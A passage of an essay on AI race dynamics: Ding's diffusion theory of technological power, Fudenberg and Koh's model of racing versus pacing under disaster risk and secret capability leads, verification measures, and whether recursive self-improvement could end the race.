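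Kang doubts that diffusion explains Japan's failure. Japan had far fewer people, and its politicians avoided economic reform for decades. Its economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, and Kang finds this more telling than any difference in the spread of computers. He also suggests that if 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity, as Ding reports, China may be better than expected at putting new technology to use.

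Drezner's objection is more serious for anyone applying the theory to AI. A general-purpose technology is easy to recognise only in hindsight, and its effects on productivity can take a generation to appear. Ding replies that researchers can get some idea early on, for example by counting the fields of invention whose patents mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions make diffusion succeed, since Ding mostly infers this from the outcome. Ding concedes the point and suggests that decentralised systems may do better. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he also said that the theory explains only how technology contributed to Britain's rise.

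If Ding is right, a government that skips safety tests to release a model three months earlier gains little national power, because the benefits depend on decades of training and adoption. This weakens the premise that early deployment brings a lasting advantage. Governments still have some reason to hurry, because Ding's theory concerns productivity, and a new weapon or a way to break ciphers can be useful before it has spread through the economy. A government that acted on the theory might also deploy AI unsafely by rushing it into hospitals and power grids before engineers understood how it fails there.

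### A race that never ends

Fudenberg and Koh examine how rivals behave when no achievement ends the race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a pause to full speed. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate that is always slower than full-speed development. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

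*Racing* means that both firms go at full speed, and *pacing* means that both advance only as fast as the threshold rises. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version of the model, disasters occur at a constant rate λ whenever capability is above the threshold. Two firms that start level at the threshold then face three possibilities:

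- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last and unconditional racing cannot.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together. The upper limit is what a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races on.

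Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 30 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits on the disaster rate are then 5 and 20 per cent a year. Between these limits, both firms would do better if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. They could therefore keep racing at a disaster rate just under 20 per cent a year, which makes a disaster more likely than not within four years.

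Faster safety research helps prevent racing in this model. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed, the limits fall to 2.5 and 10 per cent, so a disaster rate of 15 per cent now rules out unconditional racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, making a technology somewhat safer could lead cautious states to deploy it. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can continue despite very rapid safety progress if the risk grows steadily with the distance above the threshold.

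Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. States competing for relative power may resemble firms for which β is nearly as large as α, since one side's gain is the other's loss. If β rises from 30 to 39 per cent in the example, the lower limit drops from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Two such rivals gain almost nothing by speeding up together, so even a small risk of disaster makes pacing worthwhile for both. But the upper limit stays at 20 per cent, so mutual suspicion can still keep them racing.

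Pacing is also hard for the leader, which has to let a firm that is behind keep racing until it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, if the rival will never slow down, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and continuing to race is worth 0.3448. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader will not wait, because its existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and safety would take too long to catch up.

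### Hidden capabilities

A firm can punish a rival for speeding only if it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a firm develops a model internally and when it releases it. At release, the model starts to earn money and create risk, and the rival first sees it. A firm can use this delay to build up a lead in secret.

In the example with limits of 5 and 20 per cent, if firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year and the disaster rate is 10 per cent, pacing holds as long as cheating is discovered within about three years and four months. At a disaster rate of 6 per cent, cheating must be discovered within about eight months. If it can stay secret for longer, cheating is profitable, even though both firms know that discovery would set off a permanent race.

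This view of openness differs from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a single contest decides everything, so information mainly shows each team how little safety it can maintain and still compete. In a race without an end, information also lets each side respond to what the other does, and the threat of a response keeps both slow.

According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has taken two steps in this direction. It has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who follow a company's work from within. It has also published how the *perplexity* of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has changed over time, and suggested this could help pace development. Perplexity would provide a single scale that stays useful for longer than an exam. But it doesn't measure what a model learns after its basic training, and thezvi thinks Kimi K3 was further behind in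 basic training than in later training. A treaty based on perplexity might therefore understate how close China was.

### No last chance, and no moment of safety

A laggard about to lose a race with an end point has one last chance to gamble, but if the race has no end point, it can expect another chance with the next generation of models. Interconnects AI describes open models as being in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. For a laboratory in that position, a bad year is not a final defeat, so it has less reason to risk everything on an untested system.

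In a race with no end point, the leader always gives up something by being cautious. NASA could slow down after Apollo 11 because it had already won the race to the Moon. An AI company that leads today will need a new model within months to keep its lead, so every safety test takes time or staff that could have gone toward that model.

Suppose that a rival's permanent victory would be half as bad for a state as a shared disaster, and that hurrying cuts the chance of that victory by 50 percentage points. The state will then accept up to a 25 per cent risk of disaster in order to hurry. If ten rounds replace the single contest, and losing a round is only a tenth as bad while a disaster is as bad as before, the state will accept a risk of no more than 2.5 per cent in each round. If it takes that risk every time, the chance of at least one disaster over the ten rounds is about 22 per cent.

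The endless race is therefore only slightly safer in this example, but it gives the two sides more chances to change course. They can learn from a near miss in the third round or reach an agreement before the fourth. The advantage disappears if each round is more dangerous than the last, which many AI researchers expect as systems become more capable.

### Would self-improving AI end the race?

Some people think that the AI race has an end point. If AI systems can do AI research, each will help build a better successor, and a small lead could grow until nobody can close it. In November 2026 thezvi wrote that this *recursive self-improvement* was approaching, and Kan and colleagues already include it as one of the fields in their benchmark.

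A small lead could become more important if capabilities grow faster. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a three-month lead means handling tasks about one and a half times as long. If it doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. Small leads that had counted for little would then largely decide the race. The laggard would have a last chance to gamble again, and the threat of racing in future would lose its force because one side might no longer be able to race.

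One answer is that a leader can widen its gap in ability without winning. A follower that stays three months behind still gets everything three months later, unless the leader uses those months to stop it. The follower may also keep learning from the leader. thezvi believes that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's models. By Ding's reasoning, better AI brings power only after people in factories, offices and armies have learned to use it. Wei and Solingen wonder whether AI could be an exception, since systems that replace workers might spread without people having to learn new skills. If so, the decades of delay that Ding found in earlier revolutions would be a poor guide to how soon AI brings power.

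The other difficulty is that nobody outside the laboratory could see when AI reached the decisive stage of taking over research. The Moon landing was broadcast around the world, but this change would happen gradually, inside companies that keep their best models to themselves. A mistaken belief that a rival had reached that stage could make a government hurry, as fear of a German bomb once did, even if the race turned out to have no end.
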